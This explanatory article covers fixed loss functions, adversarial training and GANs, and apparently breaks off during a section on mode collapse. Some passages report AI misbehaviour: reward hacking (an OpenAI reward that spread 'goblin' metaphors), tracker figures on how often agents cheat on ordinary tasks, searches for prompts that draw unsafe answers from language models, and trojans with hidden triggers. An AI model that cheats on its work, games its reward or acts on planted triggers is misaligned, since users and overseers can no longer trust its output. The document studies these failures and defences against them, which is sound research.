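# Adversarial training and intrinsically motivated exploration as responses to fixed loss functions, and their limits in very large search spaces

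## What a fixed loss function is and how it can fail

Machine learning builds computer programs by adjusting them to data or experience, so that people don't have to write every rule by hand. Most of it works by minimising a loss function, a rule that scores the program's output, with lower scores being better. Designers usually choose the loss function before training and keep it the same throughout, which makes it a fixed objective. Adversarial training and intrinsically motivated exploration are two families of methods that make the objective less fixed. In adversarial training, a second process searches for ways to raise the loss that the learner is lowering. In intrinsically motivated exploration, the learner earns rewards computed from its own experience, such as rewards for surprise, improvement, or reaching a goal it set itself. Researchers disagree about how far either family removes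 the problems of a fixed objective, especially when there are far too many possibilities to try.

### Loss, reward and search space

Suppose a program has to predict taxi fares, and the training data consist of three trips: 1 km for €2, 2 km for €4 and 3 km for €6. The program multiplies the distance by one adjustable number, *w*. (Adjustable numbers like this are the program's parameters; a large neural network has billions.) A common loss for such a problem is the mean squared error,

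$$L(w) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(w x_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the distance of trip *i* and $y_i$ its fare. At *w* = 0 the program predicts a fare of zero for every trip, and the loss is about 18.7.

Gradient descent is the standard way to bring this number down. It computes the slope of the loss at the current *w* and moves *w* a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}.$$

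Here $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta$ = 0.05, the first step takes *w* to about 0.93 and the loss to 5.3; the second takes *w* to about 1.43 and the loss to 1.5. The steps shrink as *w* approaches 2, where the slope is zero and the loss cannot fall further. This is supervised learning, in which every training input comes with its correct answer and the loss measures how far the prediction is from that answer.

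Reinforcement learning has no list of right answers. An agent acts in an environment, and the environment returns a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed: training tries to make it large. Take a small maze in which S is the start, E the exit, # a wall and a dot open floor:

```
. . . E . . .
. # # # # # .
. # . . . # .
. # . S . # .
. . . . . . .
```

The agent moves one square at a time. Its policy is the rule that picks a move for each square, and the designers might set a reward of 1 for reaching E and 0 for everything else. What the agent maximises is the expected discounted return, which Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2023), in *General intelligence requires rethinking exploration*, write as

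$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the policy, $\theta$ its parameters, $r_t$ the reward at step *t*, and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the shortest route out of the maze (11 moves) scores higher than a 15-move route, about 0.31 compared with 0.21. Gradient methods also work here, but the agent has to estimate the uphill direction from its own trial runs.

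The search space is the set of everything a method could try. For the taxi program, it is the possible values of *w*, which lie on a single line. For the maze, it is the set of policies. The agent has to choose among four moves at each of 25 squares, so there are 4<sup>25</sup> policies, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. A method that follows slopes will visit almost none of them.

### Unsupervised methods minimise an objective too

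Unsupervised learning uses data without labels, but it can still have a fixed target. In *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, Cisneros (2022) gives the example of K-means, a well-known method for sorting data into clusters. K-means places a set number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps. This process minimises the sum of the squared distances from the points to their centres. The designers fixed both the distance measure and the number of clusters in advance.

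The pattern goes well beyond clustering. Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, showed that one loss covers techniques from clustering, dimensionality reduction (compressing data into fewer numbers), contrastive learning (pulling related examples together and pushing unrelated ones apart), spectral graph theory and supervised learning. For each data point *i*, a target distribution $p(j|i)$ gives the probability that point *j* counts as its neighbour, and a learned distribution $q(j|i)$ gives the same probability according to the model. The loss is the average mismatch between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

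$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p(j|i)\log\frac{p(j|i)}{q(j|i)}.$$

This loss is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The methods differ in how they construct *p* and *q*. In most of them *p* stays fixed during training, and *Beyond I-Con* (2025) describes it as "typically a fixed 'supervisory' distribution". Alshammari and colleagues also allow a method to learn *p*, but warn that the designer must then guard against trivial solutions. For example, if both distributions can change, both can become uniform, which reduces the loss to zero even though the model has learned nothing about the data.

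### Three ways to fail

A fixed loss function can fail in three ways that are often confused. In misspecification, the loss omits something the designers wanted, so a low loss does not guarantee a good result. In deception, the loss is lowest at the right solution, but the steps that reduce it lead somewhere else. In exhaustion, the learner has nothing more to learn from the loss or the data behind it.

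An optimiser that always found the lowest loss in the whole search space would eliminate deception, but exhaustion would arrive sooner. Misspecification would probably get worse, because the optimiser would be more likely to find any gap between the loss and what the designers intended.

**Misspecification.** The first of Cisneros's two complaints about objective functions is that people often cannot write down what they want. For example, a walking robot should not fall over, but a formula for that would have to change with the terrain and any damage to the robot's limbs. Designers instead use substitutes such as "head not touching the ground", which leave out many of the ways a robot can fail.

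Supervised learning has the same problem. OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a classifier that was meant to find disease in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Its answers looked right on the training data because hospital and disease were correlated there. In reinforcement learning this is usually called reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) defines as exploiting misspecified objectives to get high reward without satisfying the intended goals. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* had already described in 2016 how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to put collecting reward above every other measure of success.

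OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's GPT-5 models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". It then compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher. Nobody had intended to encourage these words, but training increased the reward as it was specified, and using them was one way to increase it.

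As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, although the reward applied only to the Nerdy condition. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, helped by a loop in which the model's outputs, including its tics, went back into later training data. The evidence for the reward's role is fairly direct because the audit held the task constant, but the explanation of how the habit spread is more of an inference. Staff removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so they also had to add an instruction telling the model to leave the creatures out.

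Unlike goblins, cheating on assigned work can do harm, and current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, lists results including 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures don't show which training reward, if any, taught a given model to cheat. But such a wide spread suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, and that training with rewards does not always produce the same amount of reward hacking.

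**Deception.** In the maze, a reward given only at the exit offers a beginner almost no guidance, because nearly every early attempt scores zero. A designer might therefore score each attempt by how close to E the agent stopped, counting squares and ignoring walls. At S the distance is 3. Moving up one square reduces it to 2 but puts the agent in a dead end directly under the wall. The route to the exit goes down, around the side and back along the top, and along it the distance first rises from 3 to 7. The first square on that route that scores better than the dead end is the one next to the exit.

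An agent that keeps only changes that improve its score will therefore stop under the wall. The score correctly identifies the goal, since it reaches zero only at the exit, and the agent still has more to learn. It gets stuck because the route to the exit requires steps that temporarily worsen the score, and its search method rejects them. If the designer had measured walking distance around the walls, every step along the correct route would have improved the score. But computing that distance requires already knowing the maze, and nobody has that knowledge for an unsolved problem.

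Cisneros's second complaint is that robust paths to complex objectives are often deceptive, passing through developments that at first appear to work against the goal. He cites the history of life and earlier work by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose novelty search drops the distance score altogether and has had its best-known tests in mazes of this kind. Examples from nature show that deceptive problems exist, but not how many of the problems engineers care about are deceptive. The success of plain gradient descent across much of machine learning is a reason not to assume that most are.

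**Exhaustion.** Once the taxi program reaches *w* = 2, it fits its three trips perfectly, so more training changes nothing. But it has not learned night rates, because none of the trips took place at night. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) calls this a "learning wall". Its examples range from image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a fixed collection of pictures, to agents trained on Atari video games. These agents may find a good policy and then stop acquiring new strategies once their learning curve flattens.

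A flat curve is weak evidence by itself, though. An agent stuck under the wall in the maze has the same flat curve as an agent with nothing left to learn. To tell them apart, one needs to know whether a better policy exists in the same environment.

Jiang and colleagues give exhaustion its most general form. They argue that supervised learning and reinforcement learning both stay inside a static data generator. For supervised learning the generator is the dataset. For reinforcement learning it is the simulator, the program that plays the part of the environment, and it determines which experiences an agent could ever have. Reinforcement learning does explore, but exploring inside a simulator changes only how often, and in what order, the agent meets experiences that the simulator already contains. An agent that has solved every maze a simulator can draw has no use for further mazes from it.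 (A generator can also fail at the other end: Jiang and colleagues note that tasks far beyond an agent's ability are not informative either.)

This seems right for a single training run, but it is less decisive as a practical limit, for two reasons. First, a static simulator can be vast. Jiang and colleagues count NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every play, as static, and a learner may hit other limits long before it exhausts a generator of that size. Second, developers collect new data and train again after each run, so the generator changes between runs even if it is fixed within each.

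Retraining brings its own difficulty when the new data come from the model itself. Jiang and colleagues imagine a virtual shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, its training data fill up with Amazon's pages, it gets better at using them, and eventually it never looks anywhere else. Formally, the model settles at parameters $\theta^*$ that satisfy

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta^*)}\big[L(Z,\theta)\big],$$

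where $D(\theta^*)$ is the distribution of data *Z* that the model's own behaviour produces. The model is already the best possible fit to the data it generates, so training again leaves it where it is. There may be far better shops, but the loss contains no trace of them. The goblin loop was a mild case of the same feedback, in which outputs with a quirk became training data that strengthened the quirk.

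### Two responses

Adversarial methods make the loss adapt by adding a second process designed to raise it. This mainly addresses exhaustion, because an opponent or task setter that improves along with the learner can keep supplying problems the learner has not yet solved. One branch instead addresses a particular misspecification. It trains models on deliberately altered inputs because an average loss over ordinary examples does not measure how a model behaves on the worst inputs.

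Intrinsically motivated exploration replaces the single loss with many losses that the learner generates for itself. It was first aimed at deception and the related problem of rewards too rare to learn from. In the maze, a bonus for seldom-visited squares would soon push the agent out from under the wall, because the pocket around S has only six squares and their novelty wears off. Versions in which the learner sets its own goals are also aimed at exhaustion, because the learner does not depend on its designers for the next task. Neither response is a general cure for misspecification, since a bonus for unfamiliar squares, for example, carries no information about what the designers forgot to ask for.

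"Adversarial training" has three meanings, and the work collected by Samvelyan covers all of them. The oldest in deep learning involves adversarial inputs, such as a picture altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For language models, the inputs are prompts. Samvelyan's Rainbow Teaming searches for varied prompts that draw unsafe answers from a model, and fine-tuning Llama 2-chat 7B on the results made it much less vulnerable to a second round. The second meaning involves opposed learners, such as two agents that play a competitive game and each improve by beating the other. The third involves adversarial task setters, which choose the environment in which the learner must act. Samvelyan's MAESTRO combines an opponent with a task setter, picking pairs of opponent and environment on which the learner has high regret, meaning a large gap between the best achievable return and the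 return it gets.

The opponent controls something different in each case and has a different space to search. An opponent that alters a picture usually searches a small set of changes around one image. A rival player searches all the policies it could follow, and a task setter searches all the tasks its generator can express.

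## Adversarial training against worst-case inputs

A classifier can do well on ordinary pictures and fail on nearly identical ones. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses a normally trained network as a baseline on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. The network labelled 94.8% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% after an attack slightly changed their pixels. Images altered this way are so rare in ordinary data that they barely affect an average loss.

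Adversarial training on inputs replaces that average with an average of worst cases. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here *x* is an image from the data $\mathcal{D}$, *y* is its correct label, $\delta$ is a perturbation added to the image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the opponent may use. For CIFAR-10, $\mathcal{S}$ usually allows each colour value to change by at most $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging perturbation of each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.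 These images therefore change as the network changes, even though the inner maximum is a fixed function of $\theta$.

If this objective gets close to zero, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the network, and Mądry and colleagues call that a guarantee. But it holds only if training finds the real maximum, or something close to it, and if $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes that occur in use.

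### One training step

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this setting climbs the loss instead of descending it. For one image, a training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a starting $\delta$ at random within the bound.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each colour value, leaving $\theta$ alone.
3. Move each colour value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
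4. Project back into the bound, by cutting any total change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then update $\theta$ with an ordinary gradient step that lowers the loss on the altered image.

Steps 2 to 4 together are

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255. If a colour value has already moved up by 7/255, another step would take it to 9/255, so the projection sets it to 8/255.

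Changing the network also changes which perturbation is worst, so the update to $\theta$ may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, which shows that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because their losses have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

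### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total score is above zero. The opponent does the most damage by moving every input by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The score then drops by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the drop is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Each input contributes only about 0.0003, but the total is enough to move an image with a score of 0.9 into the wrong class.

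Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its signs are random and most of the changes cancel. The typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the worst case. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which set out this linear argument, also tested noise as a training method. Networks trained on random noise still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial images.

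No search is needed in the linear case, because the formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. With labels *y* of +1 or −1 and the usual logistic loss, adversarial training becomes the minimisation of

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w^\top x+b)\big)\Big),$$

averaged over the data, where *b* is a constant added to the score. Each example has to clear the boundary by an extra $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Once it does so comfortably, the penalty has almost no effect.

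Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation, since its tests found that adversarial images lie across many of the separate linear pieces that make up a network. The arithmetic shows that a large number of inputs is enough to make a classifier fragile, but it doesn't establish why deep networks in particular are fragile.

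### Early results and the limits of the search

Goodfellow and colleagues used a single large step, which they called the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it made one kind of network misclassify 89.4% of altered images. Training on an equal mix of clean and altered images cut the error rate to 17.9%. It also reduced their larger network's error on clean digits from 1.14% to about 0.78%.

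Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against large single-step attacks fitted the narrow range of images those attacks produce and had no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD worked much better. Their MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of digits under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

The CIFAR-10 result also shows how much a robustness score depends on how hard the attacker searches. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Each figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better search could only lower the measured accuracy.

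PGD could miss the worst perturbation because it tries very few of the possible ones. Within 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 levels, so one small image has up to 17<sup>3072</sup> versions, or about 10<sup>3780</sup>, and PGD tries ten or twenty. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that this is enough. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that isolated and much worse perturbations could exist. That caveat matters because 100,000 runs of one method are weak evidence about perturbations that method tends not to reach.

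Weak searches have misled researchers many times. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 defended models. They found that the original papers had overstated robustness, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, now scores every entry with AutoAttack. It also invites attacks designed for particular defences, in case developers have tuned their models to the standard test.

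Certified robustness avoids the search for worst-case inputs. One approach, which *LipNeXt* (2026) scales to networks with a billion parameters, limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the correct class leads by more than the scores could shift within a given distance, no perturbation within that distance can change the answer. So far this works only for small distances. In the *LipNeXt* comparison on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy at a distance of 108/255 without extra synthetic data was 49.0%, from an earlier method with 71.6% clean accuracy. Distance here is the Euclidean length of the change across all input values. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 443/255, roughly four times as large.

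### The record on CIFAR-10

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack. The previous record, set by Bartoldson and colleagues, was 73.71%. *MeanSparse* improved on that without further adversarial training, by blocking small variations of an already trained network's internal signals around their averages.

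| | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 99.5% | – |
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Large-scale PGD training, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same with signal blocking, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| People (estimate) | – | 90.46% |

The 2017 figure was measured with a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the improvement since then is probably somewhat larger than the table shows. None of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison is newer than 2024, which might mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have moved on to other problems, such as language models.

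The human figure is a rough estimate. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong, and the estimate assumes that people would get the other 7,371 right. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not human vision. Still, the review matters for the benchmark, because the team judged 727 of the images invalid. The attack had left them too ambiguous to label or had made them look like a different class. One picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people shown it.

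With the invalid images removed, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. People are still well ahead, but no classifier should be expected to reach 100% on the original test. The bound of 8/255 was meant to allow only changes that don't matter, but for some images it allows changes that do, so the misspecification problem recurs in the definition of the opponent's moves.

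### What robustness costs

Each training step takes much more computation, because the attack has to run first. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as normal training, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) puts the figure at ten times. Robust training also needs more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the network that reached 73.71% trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from generative models. Training it took more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations.

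To see how far more scale could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For perfect synthetic images it simplifies to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants ($\alpha$ is no longer the attack's step size). A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects *E*. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, close to the human estimate. Reaching the human level would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, up to a billion times the budget of the record run. An extrapolation that long is uncertain, and a better training method could change it. Even so, simply spending more on the current method looks hopeless.

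Networks also have to be larger to be robust. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although normal training could make the same networks accurate.

Robust models usually do worse on unaltered images. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's main comparison are on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, partly because some of them use older or smaller designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

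Developers can adjust this trade-off with a widely used loss called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the normal loss on the clean image. The penalty is for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions, and giving it more weight favours robustness.

### Perturbations missing from training

A limit on colour values doesn't cover many harmless changes to a photograph, such as a slight tilt or blurring from fog. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only against the standard 8/255 perturbation. It was 50.98% accurate against that attack and did better against several others, including 56.27% against one that shifts colours. But it was only 6.34% accurate against an attack that slightly moves parts of the image. When the opponent could choose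 the worst of twelve attacks for each image, accuracy fell to 1.31%.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had found much the same on ImageNet, where the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks not used in training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types and found that robustness to one type could reduce robustness to another. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, saw the same effect in most of their ImageNet runs, but they also report that some runs improved and that earlier researchers had found benefits from the same kind of training. Whether training helps or hurts seems to depend on details such as the size of the perturbations.

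Robustness carries over to perturbations similar to those used in training, but less well to different kinds. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network on photographs covered by translucent geometric patterns. The network was robust to new shapes but not to new colours, whereas six people tested on similar images stayed above 93% accuracy throughout. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a spam filter trained on two ways of disguising messages came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on the full set when tested on related disguises, but did markedly worse on disguises that work by a different mechanism.

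The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of perturbation. Dai and colleagues trained a network against the worst of four attacks for each image. Its accuracy under the worst of the four was 37.4%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on one attack, but training took about 61 hours instead of 9. Adding attacks one at a time takes less computation, but the network can lose robustness to earlier ones. Fine-tuning on a second attack reduced accuracy on the first from 69.7% to 45.5%.

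Dai and colleagues reduced the forgetting by penalising how far an attack can move the network's raw output scores. With the penalty, accuracy on the first attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The penalty also helped a little against attacks not included in training. For the network trained only on the standard perturbation, it raised accuracy from 6.3% to 19.5% on the spatial attack, and from 1.3% to 5.5% under the worst of the twelve attacks. At 5.5% accuracy, the network is still not robust in any practical sense.

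*The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, bears on how far $\mathcal{S}$ should expand. It argues that any classifier that makes errors is vulnerable in principle. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has another that is right 99.9% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. The attacker can look for inputs on which the two disagree, and the first classifier will be wrong on about ten out of eleven of them. On this view, full robustness means perfect accuracy on every input.

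A commenter replied that this counts too much as an attack. A cat detector that mistakes a close-up of the sun for a cat has made an error, but slightly altering a likely photograph would not produce that picture. The disagreement is over which inputs the opponent may choose. Restricting the opponent to small changes leaves out many realistic failures, while allowing any input turns the inner maximisation into a search for every mistake the classifier could make.

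### Language models

The search is harder for language models because text is made of discrete tokens. Tokens can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's colour value can be changed by 2/255, so gradient steps don't apply directly to prompts. Developers can instead search for prompts that produce unwanted responses and train on them, as in Samvelyan et al.'s Rainbow Teaming. However, Rainbow Teaming tested the retrained model by running the same search again, which is weak evidence about how the model would respond to prompts found by other methods.

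Adversarial training takes less computation when it makes small changes to a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens before processing them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) build on this approach in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. Their method also gives more weight to the training examples that remain hardest, by optimising against the worst reweighting within a set distance of the original data. They write that language models remain vulnerable to new attack strategies despite safety training, and that existing adversarial training is computationally demanding and hard to scale.

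Latent adversarial training goes deeper, and perturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Casper and colleagues split the model into an early part *f* and a later part *g*, and write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The perturbation now changes the activations passed between the network's two parts. The rationale is that later layers represent concepts more compactly than raw inputs do, so a single shift in the activations might trigger a failure that would take a very long search to trigger with an input.

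Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to attacks absent from training. On ImageNet, latent adversarial training improved this trade-off by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, but on a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only 1.1%. They also tested several layers to perturb and kept one that performed well, which somewhat favours the method.

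Casper and colleagues also worked with a language model that contained trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted during training and set off by a particular trigger. In some configurations, ordinary and latent adversarial training both failed, making the model more likely to respond to its trigger.

For safety training, developers often use a targeted version. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives its objective as

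$$\min_\theta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2<6}\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big),$$

where *y* is a harmless answer to the prompt and $\tilde{y}$ a harmful one. The opponent shifts the activations to make the harmful answer more likely, and training then changes the parameters to make the harmless one more likely despite the shift. The inner search takes 16 PGD steps.

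According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent adversarial training improves robustness but needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful. The paper proposes training on general personality traits instead of specific harmful requests, and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the resources needed for adversarial training by not updating all of the model's parameters.

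It is also harder to say what success would guarantee. Anyone can look at an image altered within a limit of 8/255 and judge the change, but a limit of 6 on a shift in activations corresponds to no known set of prompts. As Casper and colleagues point out, some internal states cannot arise from any real input, so part of the training may defend against impossible situations. Some real prompts may also shift the activations further than the limit allows, and low loss within the limit gives no assurance about those prompts.

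## Opponents and task setters that adapt to the learner

An attack such as PGD starts from scratch on every image. A second learner used as the opponent can instead improve throughout training, which makes it a more promising answer to exhaustion. But the two learners may keep adapting to each other without either getting better, and an opponent that chooses the tasks may choose impossible ones.

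### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a way of producing new data, such as images, that resemble a collection of real ones. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. The discriminator's loss is

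$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

which is low when real images get probabilities near 1 and generated images get probabilities near 0. In the original game the generator's loss is simply $-L_D$, so whatever one network gains the other loses.

That version works badly at the start, when the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with confidence. If it gives an image a probability of 0.01, the term $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested a different loss for the generator in practice:

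$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))].$$

This loss is about a hundred times steeper at a probability of 0.01, and it has the same solution. Training alternates between a gradient step for the discriminator, on a batch of real and generated images, and a step for the generator against the updated discriminator. Nobody has to write a formula for what makes a picture look real, because the discriminator learns one and keeps revising it.

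For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of the image among real and generated images. If some kind of image is three times as common among the real ones, the discriminator gives it 0.75, and the generator can lower its loss by making more of that kind. This pressure disappears only when the two distributions match. The discriminator then outputs ½ for everything, and its loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no other generator is optimal, so at its best a GAN reproduces the variety of its training data and adds none.

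Their proof that training reaches this point assumes that the discriminator is optimal at every step and that the generator's distribution can change freely. In practice, training updates the parameters of two networks instead. Ian Goodfellow acknowledges in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the convergence results depend on convexity and do not apply to deep networks.

### Why training can circle the solution

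Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, demonstrate the difficulty with a game that has only two numbers in it:

$$f(x,y) = xy.$$

One player controls *x* and lowers *f*, while the other controls *y* and raises it. The solution is (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone. The slope of *f* is *y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction, so if both players take gradient steps at the same time, the updates are

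$$x \leftarrow x - \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta x.$$

The players start at (1, 0) with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, then move to (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2). Their squared distance from the solution goes from 1 to 1.01 to 1.0201. Each step multiplies it by $1+\eta^2$, so it keeps growing. After about 63 steps, the players have gone once around the solution and are 37% farther from it than when they started.

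A smaller step size slows the outward drift but doesn't stop it. At 0.01, the players still drift outward by about 3% per lap, and each lap takes about 628 steps. The taxi program didn't have this problem because its loss function stayed fixed while *w* moved downhill. Here, each player's correct step changes the slope that the other player is following.

If *y* responds to the new value of *x* instead of the old one, the players stay within a bounded distance of (0, 0) but keep circling it. Gidel and colleagues proved that the average of all the positions visited then converges to (0, 0).

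Another remedy is extrapolation, in which the players take a trial step, compute the slopes there, and apply those slopes from where they started. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1) and the actual step to (0.99, 0.1). The squared distance falls to 0.9901 and keeps shrinking by that factor with each step. In tests on CIFAR-10, averaging and extrapolation improved standard measures of image quality by 4–6%. This modest gain suggests that circling was only part of those GANs' problem.

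### Mode collapse

A GAN can also settle on a narrow range of outputs, a failure called mode collapse. A mode is one of the distinct kinds of example in the data. A generator trained on handwritten digits, for example, might produce only sevens, each of which looks real. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014 and warned that it can arise when the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator.

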